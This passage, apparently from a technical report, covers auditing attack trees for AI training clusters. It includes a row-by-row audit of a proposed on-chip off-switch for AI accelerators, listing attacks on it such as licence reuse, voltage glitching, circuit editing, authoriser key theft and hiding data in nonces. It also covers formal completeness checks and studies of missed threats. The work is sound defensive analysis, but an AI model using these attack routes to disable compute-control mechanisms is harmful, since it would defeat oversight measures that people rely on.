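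The simplest problem is a weak countermeasure. Nishihara and colleagues point out that a countermeasure removes some effects of an attack and leaves others. For example, encrypting and authenticating the links between servers stops an intruder from changing gradients unnoticed, but the intruder can still delay them. A threat model that lists "encryption" beside "attack on the network" does not separate these two effects.

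Defenders may also put effort into the wrong leaf. Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose users argued about the length of their encryption keys. Doubling the length makes the encryption harder to break, but an attacker could much more easily record what the victim types. A longer key therefore makes the attacker's overall goal, the root of the tree, almost no harder to reach.

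Countermeasures can also fail together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends layering several defences, since an attacker is then less likely to get past all of them. That works best when the layers have different weaknesses. Suppose that two countermeasures each miss an attack 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. But if both rely on signatures from the same key, an attacker who steals the key defeats them together. With a 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance that both fail is

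0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 per cent.

If the developer improves both countermeasures until each misses only 1 per cent of attacks, the figure is still just over 5 per cent. All these numbers are invented. To bring the figure much lower, the developer would have to protect the key or give the countermeasures different keys.

Real proposals contain shared dependencies of this kind. All the on-chip verification mechanisms that Baker and colleagues consider need secure boot that an attacker cannot secretly disable. They find designs especially promising if they also include a private key that the system software can use to sign messages. If an attacker can defeat secure boot, a mechanism that reports how a chip is being used and another that reports what software it runs both fail, even if the threat model lists them separately. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification,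 partly so that the whole scheme can survive a failure on the chips.

An auditor can make such dependencies visible by asking what each countermeasure relies on (keys, suppliers, power, particular members of staff) and adding the failure of each as a leaf wherever it applies. The usual arithmetic then gives the wrong total, because it counts a leaf that appears in several places more than once. In an example by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, an attacker has to achieve two goals. One action achieves the first at a cost of 3, another achieves the second at a cost of 4, and a third achieves both at a cost of 2. Working up the tree, the calculation picks the third action for each goal and gets a total of 4, although the attacker pays for it only once. If that action is stealing a signing key, the calculation overestimates the cost of the attack by a factor of two.

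Finally, a countermeasure may open a new attack. In the data centre Kordy and colleagues describe, the company hires a guard, who needs keys to every room. An attacker who could not force the locks can now bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the keys. The company responds by adding remotely monitored cameras, and an auditor must then ask who can tamper with them. Lyakhov similarly used a network card's access to attack the server it was installed in.

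### Auditing the tables for an off-switch

Petrie's 2025 proposal for an off-switch in AI accelerators is a useful test case because it contains two tables of attacks with a countermeasure for each. In the main design, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip generates a random number called a nonce. The chip's owner sends the nonces to an authoriser, who signs a licence for each one. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, every operation reduces it, and the block stops doing its share of the chip's work when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

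The tables list seven attacks on the hardware and three on the systems around it. The audit below marks a countermeasure as "tested" if someone has tried it on the design, "argued" if Petrie supports it with a calculation, a published result or a reason based on the design itself, and "proposed" if the entry only names a step someone should take.

| Attack | Main countermeasures | Status | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
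|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new nonce for every licence | Argued | Tests of the random number generator on real chips |
| Using only parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit of the chip's layout | Proposed | A finished layout and the audit's results |
| Disturbing the voltage, or using a laser, to skip a check | Thousands of separate blocks, random timing, detector circuits | Argued | Attempts on a prototype |
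| Editing the circuits physically | Features too small for most common editing tools, and thousands of edits per chip | Argued | Attempts with the best available tools |
| Extracting secrets from the chip | No secrets in the main design | Argued | Proof that the finished chip matches the design |
| Sabotage during design or manufacture | Design audits and images of sample chips | Proposed | The sample size and the smallest change that the images can reveal |
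| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms, and some blocks that use none | Proposed | Finished designs for the additional blocks |
| Destroying the authoriser's keys | Backups in several places, specialised key-storage devices | Proposed | A practice recovery |
| Stealing the authoriser's keys | Several parties must cooperate to sign, and batches of chips have different keys | Proposed | The parties' names and the result of a simulated break-in |
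| Cutting off communication | Licences that last for days, emergency channels | Proposed | A practice interruption |

Of the ten countermeasures, none is tested, four are argued and six are proposed. That is normal for a design paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly places on-chip metering, including Petrie's design, in its "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described chips that need an operating licence as a proposal. A regulator could mistake a full column of countermeasures for a description of something that exists.

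The claims labeled "argued" vary widely in strength. The claim that nobody can extract a secret that the chip does not hold is about as strong as a security claim can be. The claim about physical editing is weaker because it covers only the "most common" tools, and a state may have uncommon ones.

An auditor can repeat the calculation behind the argument about reused licences. Petrie estimates that the authoriser will have issued 36 trillion licences after five years, which puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 1 in 10^25. But the stated inputs, 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips with two licences per block per day, give about 3.65 trillion. This error overstates the risk about tenfold, though the risk is negligible either way. The argument depends on the nonces being truly random, which Petrie acknowledges can be difficult to verify.

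The nearest thing to a test comes from a different design. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated message. Forzani added the circuit to the code for two GPU designs, without manufacturing chips, and confirmed that it rejects replayed messages. This supports the general idea of refusing old messages. But Forzani's circuit uses a counter where Petrie's uses random numbers, and it stores a secret key on the chip, which exposes it to an attack that Petrie's main design avoids.

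Some problems appear only when the rows are compared. To guard against a break in the cryptography, Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use a secret shared with the authoriser. An attacker could try to extract that secret, so the strong argument in the row on secrets no longer covers the whole chip. Petrie addresses this by proposing a different secret for each block and measures against probing. The countermeasures for the authoriser's keys also conflict, because every backup that protects against the destruction of a key is another copy a thief could steal. Requiring several parties to cooperate makes any one copy less valuable.

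The thousands of blocks protect much less against key theft than against tampering. An attacker who edits circuits or disturbs the voltage has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. An attacker who holds the authoriser's private key satisfies every block that relies on the matching public key, however many there are, and the owner cannot replace a key built into the circuit. Using different keys for different batches limits the damage, and the stolen key would not satisfy blocks of a different type. But the authoriser must also hold the secrets for those blocks, so someone who breaks into the authoriser may be able to take everything at once. An auditor would want to know whether the authoriser stores the keys and secrets separately.

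The off-switch also exposes chips to attacks that ordinary chips don't face. If an attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys, all the chips that depend on them stop working permanently once their allowances run out. Cutting off communication also stops the chips once their allowances run out, but only until communication is restored. Petrie lists both attacks.

A third new attack appears in the discussion at the end of the paper but not in the tables. The chip has to send out about 10 kB of nonces, and Petrie notes that this may worry operators who disconnect their data centres from outside networks to prevent leaks. Stolen data would be easy to hide in the nonces because they look random. Petrie's security goals rule out both leaks and falsified results, but neither danger has its own row. The closest is the row on sabotage during manufacture, which mentions "misuse" of the blocks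 and proposes inspecting the chips. An auditor should report the missing row, since anyone who reads only the tables would think the list was complete.

A different design would replace these problems with others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Petrie's blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them. The single enclosure in the FlexHEG design by Petrie and Aarne is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. A minimal attack set against the exposed blocks contains thousands of similar leaves, whereas one against the enclosure may contain only one difficult leaf.

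### STRIDE and attack graphs

Many engineers start with STRIDE instead of a tree. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The engineer asks which of the six apply to each component of the system. Asking about tampering at the storage servers would have uncovered the missing checkpoint branch in the altered-training tree, if the storage servers were on the list of components.

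*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied STRIDE to one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the chip. The automated workflow identified tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege as threats, because the module did not check whether the sender had permission. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests, and the remaining one went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues caution that the weakness matters only if an untrusted sender can reach the module in a finished system. They recommend three countermeasures but test none.

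STRIDE gives an auditor good prompts for finding threats, but it does not show how those threats combine. An auditor can therefore use STRIDE to collect threats and then connect them in an attack tree. For example, if exploiting the module's weakness requires an untrusted sender to be able to reach the module, the weakness and that access belong together under an AND node.

An attack graph records the states a system can be in, such as which servers the attacker controls, and the moves between them. It suits attacks that spread through a network because, unlike a tree, it can represent an intruder going from one server to another and back. However, the number of possible states can grow too fast for a computer to search, a problem that trees largely avoid, according to the 2014 survey by Kordy and colleagues.

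Nothing guarantees that an attack tree drawn by hand matches the system. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) observes that the experts who draw trees may not know every technical, social and physical aspect of the system, and it checks the tree against a model of the system's possible states.

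## Proving a tree complete against a model of the system

To prove that an attack tree is complete, an auditor needs a separate description of every possible attack. Nobody has such a description for a real training cluster, but an author can write a formal model of a simplified cluster that states every situation it can be in and every step from one to another. An auditor can then prove that the tree contains every attack possible in that model.

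Audinot and colleagues use a transition system, which is a finite set of states and a list of which states can follow each one. A path is a sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it. An attack is a path from a state where the attacker can start to one where the attacker has succeeded.

Suppose that an attacker wants a server to run altered firmware. An invented model of the server has five states:

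- Rack: the server is in its rack and the attacker has not touched it.
- Bench: the server is on a repair bench and the attacker has not touched it.
- Login: the attacker has logged in to the management controller of the racked server.
- Stored: altered firmware is on the server, which has not restarted since.
- Running: the server runs the altered firmware.

One attack goes from Rack to Login to Stored to Running. The other goes directly from Bench to Running, when someone alone with the server on the bench swaps the memory chip that holds the firmware and switches the machine on. The model contains no other steps.

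A label such as "take over the server" is too vague to compare with paths, so Audinot and colleagues label each node of the tree with a start condition and an end condition. The node stands for every path that begins where the start condition holds and ends where the end condition holds. Here the root's start condition is "the attacker has not touched the server", which holds in Rack and Bench, and its end condition is "the server runs altered firmware", which holds only in Running. The root therefore stands for exactly the two attacks.

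### Meet, Under-Match, Over-Match and Match

The sub-goals below a node also describe a set of paths. Under an OR node, this set contains the paths of all the children. Under a SAND node, it contains the paths that result from joining the children's paths end to end. Under an AND node, the children's paths may overlap, but together they must cover the whole path. Audinot and colleagues define four relations between the paths that achieve a goal and the paths that its sub-goals describe:

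- Meet: at least one path is in both sets.
- Under-Match: every path that the sub-goals describe achieves the goal.
- Over-Match: every path that achieves the goal is among those the sub-goals describe.
- Match: the two sets are the same.

The table applies them to four ways of splitting the root of the server's tree. The condition "altered firmware is on the server" holds in both Stored and Running.

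| Sub-goals | Paths they describe | Relation to the root |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the management controller, then get altered firmware onto the server | Rack–Login–Stored; Rack–Login–Stored–Running | Meet only |
| Log in to the management controller, then get altered firmware running | Rack–Login–Stored–Running | Under-Match |
| Get altered firmware onto the server, starting from the rack or from the bench | Rack–Login–Stored; Rack–Login–Stored–Running; Bench–Running | Over-Match |
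| Get altered firmware running, starting from the rack or from the bench | Rack–Login–Stored–Running; Bench–Running | Match |

The Over-Match relation means that no attack is missing. The tree in the second row has the fault that should worry an auditor most, because every attack in it is real but it omits the repair bench. The tree in the fourth row fixes this with an OR node that has one child for each starting place. The author can then split the rack child into logging in and getting the firmware to run, and that split also has the Match property.

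The third row omits nothing, but it includes a path that stops before the server restarts, and so before the attacker succeeds. A defender who relies on it may spend money on a harmless path. Audinot and colleagues accept that risk, and recommend Over-Match for designing countermeasures and Under-Match for finding a vulnerability. Experts usually start from a few example attacks, so their trees tend to have only the Meet property. Audinot and colleagues consider Match too strong to expect by default of a hand-drawn tree.

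The relations compare a node only with its immediate children, so an auditor has to check every node that has children. If Over-Match holds at all of them, no attack on the root goal is lost at any split, so the leaves together describe every such attack. *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) uses a system model to define a missing attack as one that the system allows but the tree does not capture.

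### The cost of checking

A program can check Over-Match at an OR node by testing whether some child covers each pair of a starting state and an end state reachable from it. In the repaired tree, one child covers the pair Rack and Running and the other covers Bench and Running, so the node passes. At a SAND node, the program looks for a path that starts outside the first child's start condition, ends outside the last child's end condition, or skips the stages between. The faulty tree fails the first test because an attack can start at Bench, but the first child covers only Rack.

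Audinot and colleagues proved that all these checks take polynomial time for OR and SAND nodes, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. AND nodes are harder because the program has to consider how the children's paths might overlap. For these nodes, checking Meet is NP-complete and checking Under-Match is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. For Over-Match and Match, they proved only that the problems are in co-NP, which is an upper limit on their difficulty. Anyone who finds a missed attack can therefore demonstrate it quickly, but finding it may take a very long time.

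Even a polynomial-time check can be impractical, because the transition system it runs on can grow as fast as an attack graph. Thirty servers that can each be in any of the five states have 5^30 joint states, or about 9 × 10^20. Modelers therefore represent one typical server or merge similar states, and an auditor has to ask what the simplification removed. For instance, a model of a single server cannot represent an intruder moving between servers.

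Somebody also has to build the model, as Nishihara and colleagues point out when comparing this method with their own, which checks the effects of attacks instead. Audinot and colleagues assume that the transition system already exists. Their software could produce one from a description of a site's rooms and doors, and in 2017 they were still extending it to computers.

### The Isabelle completeness theorem

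*Attack Trees in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2018) proves two theorems about attack trees using the proof assistant Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorem named "Completeness" is easy to misread.

In this work, an attack is a pair of sets, the starting states and the target states. A leaf is valid if one step leads from every starting state to some target state. An AND node is valid if its children are valid and form a chain, each beginning where the one before it ended. An OR node is valid if its children are valid, together cover all the starting states, and end in target states. By the correctness theorem, if a valid tree exists for an attack, a path leads from every starting state to a target state. By the completeness theorem, the converse holds if the set of starting states is finite and not empty.

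The second theorem therefore proves only that some valid tree exists, not that a particular tree contains every attack. Suppose a corrupted update service could also put altered firmware on the racked server, which adds a step directly from Rack to Stored. A tree with the single chain Rack, Login, Stored, Running remains valid for the attack from Rack to Running, because validity requires only one path from each starting state. The theorem still holds even though this tree omits the update service, but a check for Over-Match would reject the tree.

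Kammüller also uses the theorem in reverse, to show that an attack is impossible because no valid tree for it exists. This works in the paper's example, a system for monitoring Alzheimer's patients, which has one starting state. With several starting states, the argument can mislead. If the server's operator closed every route from the rack, no valid tree could exist for an attack that starts from both Rack and Bench, because by the correctness theorem such a tree would imply a path from Rack. The attacker at the repair bench would still succeed. An auditor who sees such an argument should ask for a separate result for each starting state.

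*Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (Kammüller, 2023) turned the theory into a program. The program starts from the initial states, follows every possible step until no new states appear, and checks whether any state it reached is an attack state. The number of states must be finite, and the computation grows with that number. The program determines whether an attack state is reachable, but an auditor checking coverage also needs to know the routes to it.

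### Generating the tree from the model

If a model of the system exists, a program could generate the attack tree from it. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which an analyst specifies the system, software searches the model for attacks, and a second program arranges them as a tree. In 2017, Audinot and colleagues had concluded from their own tool that real systems are too complex for full automation, so people would have to guide some steps.

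People have to read the tree, so the arrangement of its attacks matters. Gadyatskaya and colleagues look for the smallest tree by treating attacks as algebraic expressions. Suppose one attack is to log in to the management controller and then install firmware, and another is to log in and then change the start-up settings. Writing them separately takes seven nodes, but factoring out the shared first step, as in *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*), reduces the tree to five. Gadyatskaya and colleagues guarantee that their trees are sound, meaning that every attack in the tree is possible in the model. Whether the tree is also complete depends on the search that supplied the attacks.

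The search covers only the attacker goals it is given. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) notes that earlier tools often assume the attacker's objectives are known in advance. If the threat model's author lists stealing weights as a goal but not altering them, even a perfect generator will produce a complete tree for theft and none for sabotage.

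Loops cause another difficulty. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (2025) treats a tree as a finite set of action sequences so that verification software can work with it. But an attacker who can repeatedly log in and out of a controller has infinitely many sequences available. Defining each leaf by its start and end conditions avoids the problem, because one leaf then covers every path of any length between them. The auditor should check how a generator treats loops before accepting that it found all attacks.

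Several recent tools start from system records or catalogues of known attacks, so the analyst doesn't have to write the model by hand. The toolchain in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) reads the list of software libraries and packages on a running system and builds the tree from the published vulnerabilities that affect them. This keeps the tree up to date, but the tree cannot include unpublished vulnerabilities or hardware Trojans.

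*From Attack Tree to Model Checker* (Hussain, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) takes attack patterns from CAPEC, a public catalogue, and rewrites each as a rule that states what the attacker needs and what changes if the attack succeeds. An analyst then describes the real system as a list of facts, and software checks whether the rule applies. In one example, a satellite steers by camera while docking. An attacker capable of altering the camera's position estimate succeeds if the camera's channel has no authentication. When the analyst switches authentication on, the tool reports the attack as blocked and names the control that blocked it.

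The catalogue limits what this method can find. Of CAPEC's 558 current patterns, only 349 list both the prerequisites and the consequences that a rule needs, so the other 209 cannot become rules. Some of the 349 do not fit the vocabulary either, such as an attack that makes parts of a system wait for each other forever, because the conditions for it arise only while the system runs. Hussain and colleagues present the work as a preview and have planned an evaluation but not yet carried it out.

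Language models can also draw trees, but papers on these systems use "coverage" and "completeness" in senses that an auditor could easily misunderstand. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses several language-model agents to build attack trees from a source code repository. Its "coverage" means running the analysis on every system and every release, which is valuable but does not show whether each tree is complete. *GARAGE* (2026) gives up to 60 points for "chain completeness", the share of an attack's steps that are valid before the first impossible one. An attack with five steps whose third step fails would earn 24 points. A perfect score means that every step of one attack is valid, but many other attacks may be missing.

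### Counting the places where a Trojan would fit

A model of the system already exists for attacks in which a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, adds a circuit to a chip. Most companies that design chips send the foundry a layout file. The file gives the position of every component and wire, so a program can list every place where the foundry could add a circuit. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a program, called ICAS.

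Designers usually fill only 60 to 70 per cent of the grid on which components sit, to leave room for wiring. A foundry that wants to add a Trojan has to find enough empty sites, connect the Trojan to a wire that matters for security, and keep the connection short enough for the signal to arrive in time. To measure how hard these steps are, ICAS finds every connected group of empty sites, calculates how much of each important wire its neighbours block, and estimates the distance between the sites and the wires. It counts removable filler as empty space and assumes that the attacker already knows which wires are important.

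The result is a count of the pairs of empty space and wire that a given Trojan could use. A pair counts if the space is large enough, the wire is not completely blocked and, where timing matters, the distance between them is no more than three standard deviations above the average wire length in the chip. A count of zero means the Trojan does not fit anywhere.

Trippel and colleagues tested four Trojans. The smallest occupies 20 sites and the largest, which leaks an encryption key, occupies 2,553. For the first experiment they produced 60 layouts of one open-source processor by varying its packing density, its clock speed and how quickly its signals had to switch. Dense packing helped most, but large gaps remained even at 90 per cent density. ICAS took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes per layout, on average less than a tenth of the time needed to produce it.

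The second experiment tested a defence that fills the empty sites nearest to the important wires with circuits whose removal would be noticeable. Trippel and colleagues applied it to the processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator, and compared each with an unprotected version. The defence reduced the number of places where a Trojan could be inserted but did not eliminate them. Across the study, even the defences that worked left tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan. Trippel and colleagues suggest crowding the important wires with other wiring as well, so that nothing can connect to them.

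They treat a lower count as a sign that the attacker has to work harder. That is reasonable when comparing two defences, but a foundry needs only one usable place, so reducing the count from 1,000 to 10 does not remove the attack from the tree.

The enumeration is thorough within the limits that Trippel and colleagues state. It covers circuits that the foundry adds, but excludes Trojans that replace or remove existing circuits, which they consider easier to address earlier in the design. It also excludes attacks that make space by moving circuits, which they consider extremely difficult to carry out unnoticed. The method depends on designers to mark the important wires, and in the tests it traced the signals feeding those wires back only two levels. The test layouts used 45-nanometre technology, much coarser than that of current AI accelerators, although the method accepts files for other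 technologies.

An auditor can use such a count as evidence for part of a leaf. If the leaf is "change the accelerator's circuit before fabrication", the author should split it into adding, replacing and removing circuits, and attach the count only to adding circuits. A count of zero would mean that the tested Trojans do not fit near the marked wires. It would not rule out a new Trojan that needs fewer than 20 sites, or one that alters existing transistors without adding any.

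### Effects that the model leaves out

Audinot and colleagues use the example of a burglar who wants to reach a safe in a building without being detected by a camera. The tree's root has two alternatives, entering through a window or through the doors, which together match every path in the first model. Audinot and colleagues then add a roof window to the model and require it to be closed in both alternatives. A burglar who enters through the open roof window achieves the goal by a path that matches neither alternative, so the tree no longer has the Over-Match property. Even if the real building had a roof window all along, the proof against the first model was still correct, because it was about a building without one.

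Hussain and colleagues' software treats any fact missing from the description of the system as false, so an attack can look blocked because the analyst forgot to record one of the attacker's abilities. They therefore report that an attack is "blocked" under a stated set of facts, and never that the system is "secure".

An author can make up for some omissions by modelling the result of an attack without its cause. Kammüller's 2023 program found that an outsider could place a patient's data in the cloud under her own label, although the model did not represent how she had learned the data. In the server model, an author could add a step from Rack to Stored "by an unknown route". The tree would then need a leaf for that step, with a countermeasure that works however the firmware arrived, such as checking the firmware at every start.

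This helps only if the attack ends in a state that the model contains. Guo and Tomlinson cite attacks that changed an AI model by disturbing a GPU's memory, which can succeed while the server runs its approved firmware. The five-state server model has no state for that outcome, so a tree that matches it perfectly still omits the attack. The optical attacks on AMD's programmable chips raise the same problem. A model that records only which circuits can read a decrypted configuration has no state for an attacker who reads it from outside the chip.

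## Looking for attacks the threat model has missed

An auditor without a formal model of the system can still use the five tests in the table to look for missing attacks. Each test misses a particular kind of attack, so an auditor who can run only two should choose two that miss different kinds.

| Test | What the auditor does | Main cost | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue comparison | Looks for every entry of a public catalogue in the tree | Analysts' time, much of it spent on entries that don't apply | Attacks that nobody has published |
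| Replay of later attacks | Checks whether the tree already covered attacks published after its author finished it | Small, if the threat model has a reliable date | Attacks that nobody studies or that attackers keep secret |
| Two separate teams | Compares two lists of attacks and estimates how many both teams missed | A second full analysis | Attacks that neither team would think of |
| Seeded omissions | Deletes branches from a copy and counts how many the reviewers notice | Careful preparation and reviewers who have not seen the original | Attacks less obvious than the deleted ones |
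| Red team | Asks skilled attackers to reach the root of the tree | Specialists, equipment and a system they may damage | Attacks beyond the team's skill, budget or access |

### How much analysts miss

Someone who follows a method carefully can still miss most of the threats it should reveal. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) taught 57 master's students to use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, and asked them to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in small teams with a catalogue of template threats. The researchers decided which entries applied to the system and counted how many of these each team had found.

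In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 36 per cent of the threats that applied. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and found 31 per cent. About four in five of the threats they reported were correct, so a reader of their reports would have seen few mistakes and no sign that about two-thirds of the threats were missing.

The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, although it also reported more incorrect threats than any other team. Another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues believe the students did not realise how much they had overlooked. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more. An auditor should therefore give little weight to how long an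 author spent on a threat model or how confident the author is in it.

Professionals might do better than students, although the course offered more training than was usual at Microsoft. A more important limit is that the researchers judged the teams against the same catalogue the teams were using, so a threat absent from it counted as neither found nor missed. The study therefore measured how thoroughly the teams worked through a known list, and the teams may have found an even smaller share of all possible attacks.

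Changing the details of the method may not help much. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 students use either a version that examines each element of a system diagram or one that examines each interaction between elements. They found no significant difference in accuracy or speed. They did not compare how many threats each version missed, the only measure on which the original experiment had found a significant difference.

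### Language models as analysts

Language models make a second analysis cheap. *GARAGE*, which draws attack graphs for cars, cost about 9 cents per graph with the most expensive of the eight models tested. Several of the tests published in 2025 and 2026 did not measure whether such models find attacks that people miss, which an auditor would want to know.

In some tests, models classified threats that researchers had already listed. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) asked five models to sort threats to 5G telephone networks into STRIDE categories. The highest accuracy was 72 per cent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test that included models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity. Invalid answers included empty responses, invented categories and explanations that contradicted the chosen label. Stronger models have appeared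 since, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can classify the threats it is given.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) comes closer to testing discovery. It compares attack trees for vehicles drawn by DefenseWeaver, a system that uses language models, with trees drawn by human experts. Seven reviewers scored the trees, and the experts among them did not score their own. DefenseWeaver's trees scored at least as high in all six scenarios, with scores 41 per cent higher for detail and 6 per cent higher for logic. These scores are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that DefenseWeaver's trees cover threats more completely, because a reviewer cannot mark a tree down for omitting an attack that the reviewer has never thought of, and a more detailed tree may look more complete than it is.

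Replacing the reviewers with a language model does not solve this. *ThreatForest* acknowledges that a model judging another model's output may share its blind spots. Its developers therefore checked their panel of judges against a judge from a different model family, and the two agreed to within one grade on 97.6 per cent of the graded judgements. This shows that the grading is consistent, but both could still overlook the same missing branch in a tree.

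*ThreatLens* (2025) uses language models to build threat models for chips, including physical and supply-chain attacks. It questions verification engineers and retrieves documents. If the engineers have not considered an attack and the documents do not mention it, the language model has to identify it unaided.

### Comparing the tree with catalogues

Since analysts miss threats that someone has already written down, a comparison with published catalogues is a good place to start. For each entry, the auditor records the leaf that covers it, the exclusion that rules it out, or a gap. No single catalogue covers a training cluster, but three of them cover different parts:

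- EMB3D, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. It links threats to the properties that a device has, which makes it useful for management controllers and network cards.
- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains, lists types of flaw in hardware and software. For example, Hasan and colleagues matched the missing permission check in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator to its entry for insufficiently fine-grained access control.
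- The attack vectors in a report by RAND (2024) are ways of stealing a model's weights.

An auditor needs to know how a catalogue's compilers chose its entries. RAND drew on written sources and interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then looked for a real case of each attack that came up. It listed an attack if it found one, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. These rules exclude fanciful attacks, but they also exclude feasible attacks that nobody has observed and few experts foresee.

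RAND's list covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so it cannot show whether a tree omits ways of altering a training run. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to one system that uses generative AI and compared the results with a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. The methods did best on threats such as manipulated prompts and poisoned data, but had limited or no coverage of supply-chain threats.

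Catalogues also reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, note that security researchers have concentrated on popular accelerators, especially GPUs, and have done much less work on Google's Tensor Processing Units and chips designed specifically for language models. A developer who trains on a less studied chip will find fewer entries that apply, but this isn't evidence that the chip is safer.

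A grid can reveal gaps that are hard to see in a long list. Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, arranged 507 types of attack on language models in a grid of four targets and six techniques, then marked which cells six public security benchmarks test. The three main benchmarks tested separate cells and covered at most a quarter of the grid. Some categories, including attacks that disrupt a service, had no standard test even though researchers had published such attacks. The grid is not limited to past attacks, because 106 of the 507 types came from reasoning about possible threats rather than from published attacks.

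An auditor could build a similar grid for a training cluster. It would have 144 cells, one for each combination of six kinds of hardware (accelerators, main processors, management controllers, data processing units, network equipment and storage), eight stages of life from design to disposal, and three attacker aims (altering the result, stealing data and hiding work). Each cell would need a leaf, a recorded exclusion or an explanation of why no attack is possible there. A filled cell may still be missing other attacks of the same kind.

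### What a completeness score of 0.93 measures

Some authors score the completeness of their own threat models. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reviews 45 sources, identifies 24 variants of attack on language-model systems, and links them to the parts of such a system. It checks the result against Mistral Small 3.1 and reports a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.

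The score measures how well seven system assets, such as the model, its input interface and the hardware that runs it, match Mistral's system. Karagjaur gave each asset one point for a clear counterpart and half a point for a partial match. Six assets earned a full point. The training system earned half, because Mistral describes how to adjust a finished model but not how it trains one. The total is 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93. The calculation does not include attacks, so removing 23 of the 24 would not change the score.

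An omission can even raise the score. If the thesis had left out the training system, the score would have been 6 out of 6, or 1. Karagjaur also treated the threats to the training system as inapplicable because the match was only partial. But Mistral must have trained its model on some system, so an auditor should treat those threats as unexamined. Karagjaur acknowledges that the metric may oversimplify and that authors may be biased when they score their own threat models.

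An auditor can get a more useful figure by listing the real system's components and counting how many appear in the threat model. This figure would account for missing components, but not for missing attacks on the components that do appear.

### Replaying later attacks

Attacks published after an author finished a threat model are useful test cases because the author could not have copied them from the literature. The auditor finds the date of the last revision, collects later attacks on similar hardware, and checks whether the tree already had a branch for each one. For a 2024 threat model of AMD servers, these would include the device that researchers placed on the memory connection in 2025. If the cluster used AMD's programmable chips in its network taps, they would also include the optical probing that AMD reported in 2026.

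The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a match, because a leaf labelled "physical tampering" could match almost any attack. A reasonable rule is that the leaf must name the affected component and the effect of the attack, and that its countermeasure must address that effect.

If the tree covers 16 of 20 later attacks, or 80 per cent (invented numbers), the true share could plausibly lie between 58 and 92 per cent because the sample is so small. Even if the tree covered all 20, it could still be missing one attack in seven. These ranges also assume that the 20 attacks are a random sample of all attacks. They are not, because researchers publish attacks they can afford to study on equipment they can buy, and a state that has found a better attack will probably keep it secret.

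*GARAGE* describes a replay test of eight language models, using one documented attack each on a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW. For each attack, its developers removed the reports of it from the system's knowledge base, withheld the car's make and model, and asked the language models to work out an attack from the car's architecture. Each model made ten attempts per car. On a 100-point scale of attack feasibility, the three proprietary models averaged 59 and the five with public weights averaged 39.

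The scores varied greatly between the steps of an attack. The models' graphs were valid or partly valid 95 per cent of the time for how the attacker got in, and 99 per cent for the final effect on the car. For how the attacker got malicious code to run, the figure was only 15 per cent, because this step usually depends on details of one manufacturer's software. In the Jeep attack, the attacker had to replace the firmware of a chip that gave access to the car's controls. Only two of the eight models identified this step, one in four of its ten attempts and the other in five.

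These results are for cars and 2025 language models, so the exact figures will not carry over to a training cluster. The pattern suggests that an auditor could use a language model to check for missing entry points and attacker goals, but should ask firmware and hardware engineers about the steps between them.

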